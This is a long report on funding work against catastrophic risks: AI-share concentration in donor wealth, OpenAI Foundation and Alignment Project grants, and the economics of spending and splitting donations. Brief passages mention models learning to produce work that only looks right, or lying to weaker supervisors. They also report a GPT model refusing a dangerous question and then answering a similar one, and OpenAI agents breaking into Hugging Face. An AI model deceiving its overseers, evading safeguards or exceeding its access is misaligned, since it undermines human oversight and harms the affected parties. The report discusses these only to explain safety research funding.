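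An imaginary foundation has $10 billion, 80% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of its assets, or $500 million, each year. If AI shares fall by 75% and its other investments by 20%, it has $3.6 billion left. Giving away 5% of that would provide $180 million, so its grantees would lose nearly two thirds of their funding from the foundation. The foundation could keep giving $500 million, but it would then spend 14% of its remaining assets in the first year.

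This foundation could hold three years of grants in cash or short-term government bonds, which would take $1.5 billion, or 15% of its assets. If AI shares fell, its grantees would have time to adjust. If the shares kept rising, the foundation would give up some growth, but the loss would be modest and would come when it was richest.

Donors may struggle to sell that much. At the offer price, the founders' promised $112 billion comes to about 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in the offering. Selling them quickly would push the price down and might look like a loss of confidence. The founders would also be selling alongside other shareholders, since up to 303 million shares held by existing owners can be sold from 15 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*.

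Even if Anthropic's shares fell 80% from their offer price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion. The charities in most trouble would be those that had already hired for the boom. A research group that had doubled its staff, for example, would have to dismiss people whose skills took years to build. Charities outside AI are also preparing for the boom. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so that it can reach more people if donations surge, but it could cut back a phone order fairly easily.

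ALLFED and many other groups lost a major backer when FTX collapsed in 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press in the report carried by KSL that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But relying on several funders is not much safer if they all own AI shares. Stan similarly argues that independent scrutiny of the industry increasingly depends on the industry's share prices, using the example of Redwood Research, which investigates AI companies with Coefficient's money. A donor whose fortune comes from farmland or insurance would be worth more to such a group than the amount donated suggests, because that funding would depend less on AI share prices.

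### Money for needs nobody can foresee

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge set up in 2021, also keeps money for later, but it does not tie its investments to a particular danger. It invests donations and may hold them for decades or centuries, until its managers find an unusually good use for them. The economist Philip Trammell, whose work inspired the approach, argues that because most people prefer benefits soon, a donor willing to wait can earn interest. Later donors should also know more about which problems matter and which remedies work.

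If the fund earns 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes $11.5 million after 50 years. But a government might seize the money, the managers might drift from its purpose, or a catastrophe might leave nobody to help. If the combined chance of such a loss is 2% a year, the money has a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years, and its expected value is $4.2 million. Waiting then beats giving now if a dollar in 50 years does at least a quarter as much good as a dollar today.

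Over five years the same fund grows by only 28%, or 15% after allowing for the yearly risk of loss. That growth is a poor reason to delay AI safety research if the danger may arrive within those five years, because research builds on earlier research and early grants train the people who will use later ones. The patient fund prioritizes keeping its options open, which is most valuable if the century's greatest danger is one nobody has thought of yet. An AI safety donor already has a particular danger in mind, and can keep enough cash for a bad year while spending the rest before it is too late.

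## Money for AI resilience and alternative safety research

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for work that limits the harm AI could do. The foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. The company also contributes to The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs the fund.

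The Foundation's resilience grants would be most useful if dangerous abilities spread despite the AI companies' precautions, and the Alignment Project's grants if the companies' current methods for controlling their models stopped working.

### Promised, planned and paid

Euronews (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the $25 billion. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including on life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Even if all of that counted towards the $25 billion, the Foundation would need 25 years at that rate to keep its promise. But its giving is growing from a low base of about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

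Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In his June 2026 statement, *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would share them soon. He named four areas but no recipients. In early October, the Foundation's website still linked to this statement as its latest news on the programme.

| Purpose | Amount | Status |
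|---|---|---|
| AI resilience and life sciences | $25 billion | Promised in October 2025 |
| All programmes | At least $1 billion | Planned for the year from March 2026 |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | In preparation in June 2026 |
| Life sciences, first grants | $100 million | Announced in April 2026 |
| Public health data | Over $125 million | Announced in September 2026 |
| Community organisations | $50 million | Announced in October 2026 |

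The health data figure comes from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the community organisations figure comes from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The last four rows total about $405 million, roughly a third of it for AI resilience. The Foundation does not appear to have published how much of the resilience money it has paid out.

The company also makes its own gifts, which are easy to mistake for the Foundation's. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion to help protect essential American services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The pledge includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion in cash. In August the company chose 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience (OpenAI's *New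 policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). One of them, at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will study how experts in different countries can share warnings about AI and biological weapons. Together, the 14 projects receive $1 million plus credits for OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

### What the grants would do if a danger spread

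The one large resilience grant whose details are public went to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for signs of new diseases in sewage and nasal swabs. Ordinary tests check a sample for a list of pathogens, so someone could engineer a virus that they would miss. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. Each sample takes about 14 days to produce a result. The Foundation is paying $17.2 million to shorten that to three days within a year, process more samples and add nasal swabs in three more cities.

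A response that starts 11 days sooner faces about a seventh as many cases if infections double every four days, and about a third as many if they double every week. The warning would also let the vaccine developers that CEPI funds start earlier. But the system only reduces harm if it samples the right places and a government acts on an alarm about a virus that nobody has seen before. SecureBio accepts that protecting a whole country would take much more money, and it sees the grant partly as a demonstration that would let governments judge the cost of a full system.

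Zaremba's other biosecurity plans include making dangerous materials and expertise harder to obtain, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. He favours defences that work against any pathogen, which is sensible when nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. Air cleaning would also help against ordinary flu.

For cyberattacks, he wants to help organisations that cannot afford good security. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. A large bank can use it to repair its systems before attackers exploit them, but a small hospital or waterworks may have nobody to install the repairs. Grants would reduce harm here only if they paid for installing repairs as well as finding flaws.

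Model safety is a different kind of protection, mostly prevention. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* defines it as understanding and improving how models behave, through independent tests and research on how to interpret and control them. Once somebody has copied a dangerous model and removed its safeguards, better training at the company that built it comes too late, although defenders would at least know from earlier tests what the model could do.

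The fourth area is AI's effect on young people, where the Foundation will begin with independent research to guide families and schools. This work may be worth funding, but it has little to do with catastrophes. The Foundation has not said how it divides the $130 million among the four areas, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is insurance in this report's sense. Zaremba chose the areas for "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", which favors known dangers and available remedies over more speculative work.

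### Research in case today's methods fail

AI companies now control their models largely through training. People, or other models, rate a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of code or a proof that no person can follow, it might learn to produce work that merely looks right.

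Nobody knows whether improved versions of these methods will be enough. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project in February 2026 for a reason close to the one for buying insurance. It wanted to fund work that would still be useful if today's leading methods failed on more powerful systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Such research may be worth little if current methods keep working and a great deal if they fail. OpenAI added that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

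Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve, suggests what a different method might look like. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can defeat the best computers, but anyone with a laptop can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Researchers want similar checks for an AI system's work, so that a weak supervisor could catch errors or lies by a much stronger machine. Most useful work, such as a plan for a new drug, has no check this simple. Game theorists can approach the same problem by asking which rules would make honesty an AI system's best strategy, and cognitive scientists can study the mistakes human raters make.

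The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). The average grant was roughly £450,000, enough for a small team but not for training a leading model. Amazon's cloud business also offered £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

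Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the fund received over 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. One is LawZero, a non-profit that wants to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The fund's website lists no research results yet, which is unsurprising for grants awarded in early 2026.

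Invented numbers can illustrate the case for funding so many approaches. Suppose there is a 30% chance that today's methods fail, and each of 60 projects has a 2% chance of producing a replacement that works. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%, and the chance of being left with no working method falls from 30% to 9%. But the projects may all depend on having enough time to turn a theoretical idea into a tool, which can take a decade, and on a company being willing to use it. If there is only a 25% chance that the world has this much time, the risk of having no working method falls only from 30% to about 25%.

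The Alignment Project prioritises funding a wide range of methods, which makes sense when it cannot predict which will fail or why. It offers less continuity. Griffin expected a second round in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who have left established fields to work on unusual ideas will need funding for longer than one round provides.

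### How much is reducing the risk worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer this question, starting with a comparison to COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be justified. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount to give up.

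He also starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of $85,000. This calculation counts only people already alive.

How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, the best share satisfies:

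*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the probability of extinction and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is *η*, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets *δ* at 1%, *V* at 180 and *η* at 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP a year.

His full model limits how much of the risk spending can remove. At the starting values, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model assumes the danger arrives after ten years. The table shows the best yearly spending in the model when one assumption changes.

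| Assumption | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective.

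These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model measures the benefit in years of consumption but compares it with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety at the starting values, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction reduces the 1.8% from the shorter formula to about 0.18%.

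Spending would again be justified if the risk were higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety.

American GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so even the corrected 0.18% is about $52 billion. That is 50 times what the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend in a year on all its programmes, 400 times the resilience grants that Zaremba described and about 1,500 times The Alignment Project's first round. Companies and governments also fund AI safety, so the true gap is smaller, but these two programmes do little to close it.

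The weakest part of the estimate is *η*. Jones says only that its value seems plausible, and research on controlling machines that do not yet exist provides hardly any evidence for it. The effect of spending trillions is also a poor guide to the effect of the next $10 million. Early grants might do far more good per dollar, because the best projects are still short of money, or they might do none, because nobody has found an approach that works. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised an early version of Jones's paper as bold and simple but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

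Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if that risk is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. Because they assume that the payment removes the risk completely, their figure is the most that safety could be worth, and donors still have to find projects that provide it.

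### A funder that owns part of the company

The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from OpenAI, a company that is helping to create the dangers the Foundation wants society to survive. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and most of the other directors sit on both. The Foundation also needs the company's help, and has advertised for someone to manage its relationship with OpenAI and secure access to models for its programmes. A researcher who relies on that access has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, no matter who funds the research.

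The conflict is most likely to keep some projects from getting a grant at all. A campaign for legal limits on training new models, or legal help for whistleblowers, might reduce the risk but would threaten the value of the Foundation's shares. Neither is among Zaremba's four areas. Founders Pledge, which has no such stake, gave $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI for tests that will help European officials enforce the EU's AI law. FAR.AI had earlier shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then made its own tests and reduced the rate at which Gemini complied with requests on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

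The Foundation can fairly answer that it also plans to fund independent testing and industry standards, which could embarrass OpenAI as FAR.AI embarrassed Google. Zaremba writes that the companies' own spending on safety is not enough and calls for independent institutions to evaluate models. Publishing a bad test result may shame OpenAI into making changes, but it cannot stop a release unless a regulator or the company's own rules require OpenAI to act on the result.

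SecureBio shows how a recipient can protect its independence. One of its teams evaluates how much AI models, including OpenAI's, could help people make biological weapons. That team has its own leaders and budget. The Foundation's grant can pay only for disease detection, and it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. In April 2026, while the grant was still under discussion, the evaluators published several concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then answered a very similar one.

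This is good evidence that the prospect of $17.2 million did not silence them, but it is only one case. OpenAI had also paid the costs of that evaluation, as AI companies commonly do. Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge could become slightly more lenient each year without anyone asking them to, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

Some critics would object even if every grant went to an excellent project. OpenAI makes its models more capable, and the Foundation then pays to limit the damage that such models might do, even though the same directors could have slowed the company down. Better defences may also encourage companies to take more risks, a form of moral hazard. And OpenAI could point to the Foundation's grants when legislators ask it for something more expensive, such as delaying a model. The company's own cyberdefence pledge invites this suspicion because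 it came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Defenders reply that restraint by OpenAI alone would not be enough, because other companies are developing the same abilities. SecureBio argues that the world will need defences that do not depend on any one company's safeguards. Its detection system would work just as well against a virus designed with a rival's model, or with no AI at all. A single detection grant is also unlikely to make AI companies careless, because it leaves most of the danger in place and the companies still face lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity.

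This is a convincing argument for paying for disease detection, but it does not show that OpenAI is careful enough. A company can both support defences and slow down. Critics should watch for OpenAI citing the grants as a reason to avoid a safeguard or a law.

Zaremba defends resilience with examples from history. Cities reduced the danger of fire with hydrants, fire brigades and building codes, and electricity became safe through insulation, circuit breakers and independent testing. But building codes bind builders, so if AI follows the same pattern, it will need rules for the companies that develop models as well as help for everyone else. Societies also learned from many fires that each destroyed part of one city, and they may not get to learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way.

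The Alignment Project handles the conflict of interest better, because the donor does not choose the projects. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, or roughly a fifth of the first round. Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, governments and charities also contributed. OpenAI says that its money had no influence on the selection, which the UK AI Security Institute ran. The separation is incomplete, because the fund's advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and an adviser may have no vote on a particular grant, but the fund could say publicly how it handles these overlaps.

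The OpenAI Foundation could copy this arrangement for its own work on model safety by giving money to an independent fund. OpenAI's directors would then have no say in who tested their models. A tenth of the foundation's planned $1 billion would give the fund almost three times as much as The Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

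## Does spreading the money lower the risk?

The Alignment Project divided its first round among more than 60 projects, and Coefficient Giving divides its budget among four worldviews. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would divide a large budget among prevention, response and resilience. Dividing money may leave the world in more danger than concentrating it, because every dollar spent on a second-best project is unavailable to the best one.

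### The case for giving to one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all*, a column for the online magazine Slate, that small donors who care only about results should each give to only one charity. He imagined someone who gives $100 to the aid organisation CARE today and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If CARE is the better choice today, it will still be the better choice tomorrow, because $100 is too little to noticeably reduce the problem CARE works on.

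Behind the column is a simple piece of calculus. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the good that the next dollar would do at each of three charities. If a donor adds small amounts *x*, *y* and *z* to their budgets, the extra good is approximately:

*a* × *x* + *b* × *y* + *c* × *z*

If each charity does a constant amount of good per dollar, a donor with a fixed total to give does the most good by giving it all to the charity with the highest value per dollar. For example, if three charities do 5, 4 and 3 units of good per dollar, $100 does 500 units of good at the first charity but only 400 if the donor splits it equally among the three.

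*The one charity theorem* points out that donors who are unsure which charity is best should still give everything to the one with the highest expected value, because the estimates already include that doubt. If a dollar given to one charity is equally likely to do 10 units of good or none, its expected value is 5 units. A donor who expects a dollar to do 4 units of good at another charity should still give everything to the first.

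Investors do spread their money, but according to a later column in Slate, people who own shares in both Google and Exxon are protecting their own wealth, not trying to help both companies. Landsburg suspected that donors who split their gifts are also looking after themselves, because it is satisfying to say they helped ten charities. His test is to imagine that a friend announces a $100 gift to CARE. Few people would respond by switching their own gift to cancer research, although the friend's money does exactly as much for CARE as theirs would.

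There are some exceptions. An organisation whose political influence depends on its membership may gain more from another member than from their fee. *Philanthropic diversification* adds that new evidence may change a donor's mind, though this is a reason to switch charities from year to year rather than to split a single gift.

The most important exception is a donation larger than the best programme needs. Addison, who applies the argument to people giving less than $100,000 a year, imagines a charity whose best programme needs only $50,000 more. A donor with $80,000 should give that programme $50,000, then compare the charity's next programme with the best one elsewhere before giving the remaining $30,000.

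Many funders of insurance against catastrophes are large in this sense. Buffett paid for a third of the fuel bank. Founders Pledge's $400,000 grant for research on ending a nuclear war equals two fifths of all the foundation spending Ruhl could find that clearly went to work on the fighting itself. Whether such funders should split their money depends on how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls.

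### How fast the returns fall

In the formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the chance of extinction is the product of three failure rates, for prevention, response and resilience. Suppose that each layer is certain to fail until someone funds it, and that a funder has 97 units of money. If a layer receives *x* units, its failure chance might fall in either of two ways:

- Rule 1: 1 ÷ (1 + *x*)ᵏ, where *k* is 0.5 for prevention, 0.3 for response and 0.2 for resilience.
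- Rule 2: exp(−*kx*), where *k* is 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

This is how much of the original risk remains:

| | All in prevention | Equal split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Rule 2 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% (all in prevention) |

Under the first rule, another unit of spending on a layer cuts its chance of failure by a fraction of roughly *k* ÷ (1 + *x*), which shrinks as spending grows. The risk is lowest with 49 units for prevention, 29 for response and 19 for resilience. At that point, one more unit in any layer would cut the risk by about 1%. An equal split is almost as good, so a funder who believed this rule would not need precise estimates of *k*, but ignoring two of the layers would leave the risk much higher.

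Under the second rule, each unit of money spent on prevention removes about 5% of the remaining chance of failure, no matter how much the funder has already spent. A unit spent on response removes only 3%, so response is always a worse use of the money.

Under both rules, each extra unit lowers a layer's failure chance by fewer percentage points than the last. Under the second rule, the first unit lowers prevention's failure chance by 4.9 percentage points and the fiftieth by only 0.4. But because the layers' failure chances multiply, the funder has to compare proportional reductions, and these do not shrink under the second rule. The existence of three layers is therefore not a reason to fund all three. The advice to split a large budget is right if and only if each layer becomes proportionally harder to improve.

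Real work probably resembles the first rule more often, since funders tend to take the cheap and easy precautions first. Some projects resemble neither, because half a vaccine trial or half a pilot factory may achieve nothing. A funder that can afford only one such project should finish it before starting another. Nobody has measured these curves for nuclear war or AI, but a funder can at least check whether the last project it accepted was much weaker than the first.

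The first rule also supports Landsburg. If nobody else has given anything, a donor with less than 0.67 units should spend all of it on prevention, and resilience should get nothing until the budget passes 2 units. If others have already put 97 units into prevention and nothing into response, another unit for prevention cuts the remaining risk by 0.5%, while a unit for response cuts it by 19%. A small donor should then give everything to response. The field as a whole can therefore spread its money well even if each small donor gives to only one area. Ruhl makes this kind of argument for funding work on what happens after the first nuclear explosion.

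### Safeguards that fail together

The layer calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If two safeguards each fail with probability *f*, and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

chance that both fail = *f*² + *ρ* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

If two safeguards each fail half the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 25% of cases, so the second safeguard halves the risk. If their failures have a correlation of 0.8, both fail in 45% of cases, so the second reduces the risk by only a tenth, though it costs as much and works as often as before.

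A funder should therefore accept a much worse backup if its failures are unrelated to those of the main plan. An independent safeguard that failed 90% of the time would also lower the chance of a double failure to 45%. One that failed 80% of the time would lower it to 40%, making it the better purchase at the same price. Funders that rank proposals by each project's own chance of success will tend to reject such backups.

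Adding more safeguards may not help if their failures are correlated because of a single shared cause. For example, a correlation of 0.8 could arise because something defeats every safeguard at once 44% of the time, and otherwise each fails independently 10% of the time. Even if the funder bought a hundred safeguards, the risk would stay above 44%, so the funder would do better to work on the shared cause.

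Shared causes of failure are easy to miss when projects look different. For example, governments that kept COVID-19 vaccines for their own people could do so whatever technology the vaccines used. A funder can look for such causes by asking each project's team to list what would make it fail and comparing the lists.

Funding sources for safeguards can also fail at the same time. *on hedging your cashflow* describes the months around FTX's collapse, when cryptocurrencies and technology shares also fell. Charities had multi-year spending plans in dollars but relied on future donations with no fixed dollar value.

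Written after semiconductor and AI hardware shares had lost more than $1 trillion, *most donors get risk wrong* advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants. It suggests starting with 70% for low-risk giving backed by evidence and putting most of the rest through funds that make enough grants to survive many failures. The advice about wealth follows from correlation. The 70% is harder to defend for a donor worried about catastrophes, because almost none of the work on nuclear war or AI could qualify as low-risk and backed by evidence.

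### Caution about the world

So far the donor has counted only the average result. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may instead give extra weight to bad outcomes. In her theory, a donor takes the value of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by how likely the donor is to get at least that much. With only two outcomes:

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

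Here *p* is the chance of the better outcome, and *r* reflects the donor's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral donor uses *p* itself, while a cautious one might use *p*², so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

Buchak applies this to a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of working and a cautious donor uses *p*².

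| How the donor gives | Average good | Value to a cautious donor |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 each, and the methods work or fail together | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 each, and the methods are independent | 3 | 2.6 |
| $100 each, and exactly one method works | 3 | 3.0 |

Splitting a donation between two charities never raises the average outcome, but a cautious donor prefers to split unless the two always succeed or fail together. Such a donor might even accept a second charity that is slightly worse on average.

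This example treats the donation as the only source of uncertainty. Buchak describes three situations in which a cautious donor may do better not to split. First, a charity may protect against a danger that already exists, so money for it improves the worst outcomes. Second, the world may be so uncertain anyway that the gift hardly affects the spread of outcomes, so the charity with the higher average outcome can be the better choice even for a cautious donor. Third, most other people may be giving to one charity, so the donor can balance the total by giving everything to the other.

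Catastrophes fit the first of these situations. Buchak compares a grant that reliably does a small amount of good with two others, one that makes a disaster less likely and one that makes a windfall more likely. As a numerical example, suppose the world has a 5% chance of a disaster worth −100, a 5% chance of a windfall worth +100, and otherwise stays at 0. Each grant below adds 1 unit on average, and the cautious donor again uses *p*².

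| Grant | Average gain | Gain to a cautious donor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point | 1 | 1.9 |
| Adds a small benefit if neither happens | 1 | 1.0 |
| Raises the chance of a windfall by 1 point | 1 | 0.1 |

Caution about how the world turns out favours a grant to prevent a catastrophe over a reliable one, such as buying mosquito nets, though people often assume the opposite. With these figures, the catastrophe grant is worth nearly twice as much as the reliable one. The same caution is also a reason to concentrate the money on that grant rather than split it.

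Dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, may work the other way. Suppose nobody knows whether the first grant lowers the chance of disaster by 2 points or by nothing. An otherwise neutral donor who gives the worst estimate three quarters of the weight values it at 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5, half the reliable grant's value of 1.0. A donor with both attitudes values it at 0.96, almost the same as the reliable grant. Because the two attitudes nearly cancel here, caution alone doesn't give a donor a reason for either choice.

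Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion when the gamble affects other people. He argues that people may be as careful as they like with their own welfare, but donors should maximise the expected welfare of those they help. He accepts that donors may have other reasons to split their giving in realistic cases. Buchak leaves open whose attitude to risk a donor should use. It could be the attitude of the people the donor wants to help, many of whom would presumably want extra protection from disaster.

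Large funders can have a reason to avoid financial risk even if they are risk-neutral about lives. *Hedging Grants And Donations* suggests that because each extra dollar they spend does less good, they might insure some of the projects they fund and receive a payment when one fails. The price of the insurance would also indicate how likely outsiders thought the project was to succeed. This could work for a vaccine trial, which has a clear result within a few years, but it is hard to see who would insure a plan for ending a nuclear war.

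### Caution about the donor's own record

Donors who say they want to reduce risk often mean the risk that their own gift will achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that wanting to avoid this risk can conflict with wanting the world to be better. They describe a man with $1,000 choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he does no good at all might fall to 25%. But he thinks one charity is slightly better on average, so splitting also lowers the good he can expect to do.

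A coin toss shows how far the two aims can diverge. The numbers in this version of their example measure how good the world is after the toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 10 | 25 |

Suppose that, without a grant, the world's total is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Grant A adds 10 either way, so the total is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Grant B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the total is equally likely to be 10 or 25. Anyone who cares only about the world's total should choose B, however cautious they are, because B is at least as likely to reach any given level and more likely to exceed 20. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance.

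A donor who hates having made no difference may still choose A. If the donor values the square root of their own contribution, for example, A is worth 3.2 and B only 2.5. But B is the hedge, because it helps only when the world would otherwise be at its worst. Donors who avoid the risk of making no difference will therefore turn down the kind of grant that insurance-style funding requires.

The problem gets worse when several donors think this way. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each fund a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project does as much good as saving 1.9 lives. Each risky project saves either 4 lives or none, and exactly one of the two will work. If both donors fund safe projects, they do as much good as saving 3.8 lives. If both fund risky ones, they save 4 lives for certain. But each donor sees a 50% chance that their own risky project will fail, so both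 may choose the safe ones.

Unknown odds can have the same effect. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors bet on balls from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black. One wins on red and the other on black, so together they are certain to save at least 10 lives, and they get a small bonus for using that urn. Each may still prefer a second urn with known odds and no bonus, although switching would not make the total any more certain.

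Donors with the same goal can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as guessing wrong about each other's plans. Talking to each other may fix that, but it would not help the donors in these examples unless they began to count their results together. A shared fund makes this easier because each donor can take credit for the whole portfolio. Founders Pledge's nuclear consortium and the Alignment Project both work this way.

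Greaves and colleagues also consider someone who does not know which party will win an election and can influence the next government only by building ties beforehand. Building ties with both parties guarantees some influence. But someone trying to make the country's future less uncertain would tend to build ties only with the party whose victory they expected to be worse. Founders Pledge's grants to conservative climate groups look more like building ties with one party, especially as other donors already gave far more to groups on the left.

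The way funders report results can also mislead them. Greaves and colleagues describe a rescuer who would save two of three people after a mild landslide, or six of 20 after a severe one. If he wants to save as many people as possible himself, he should hope for the severe landslide. Similarly, a foundation that reports only the lives its pandemic response has saved will look most successful after a severe pandemic, even though more people died.

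Spreading money does protect the world when one success is enough for everyone. Suppose a funder can give one vaccine team a 50% chance of success or, for the same money, give two independent teams a 40% chance each. With two teams, the chance of at least one vaccine is 64%. The good done by two malaria charities, by contrast, adds up, so splitting a donation between them does no more good than giving it all to the better one, unless that charity is running out of good uses for the money. Coefficient's split between worldviews is more like the split between malaria charities, because a successful campaign for hens doesn't make up for a failed attempt to prevent a pandemic.

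### Why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time

A government could ask what it is worth to prevent each catastrophe, compare that with the cost, and pay for everything that passes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can go wrong when the projects are large. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve people's consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and later. Welfare is:

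−(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

Under this formula, each further loss hurts more than the one before.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project is worth funding on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe while still facing the other, and prevention costs 35%. But paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and preventing the second catastrophe is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs. The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

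The other danger affects how much prevention is worth, as well as whether society can afford it. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would pay at most 33% to prevent it. A second threat raises this to 40%, because people who expect to be poor anyway suffer more from a further loss. But society would pay only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% it would pay if the two amounts simply added up. Summing separate estimates of the value of preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war is therefore likely to give too high a total.

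Even starting with the worst danger can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but society does best by preventing only the other two. They also apply their full model to seven real dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains that the set worth preventing depends in a complicated way on how patient and risk-averse society is.

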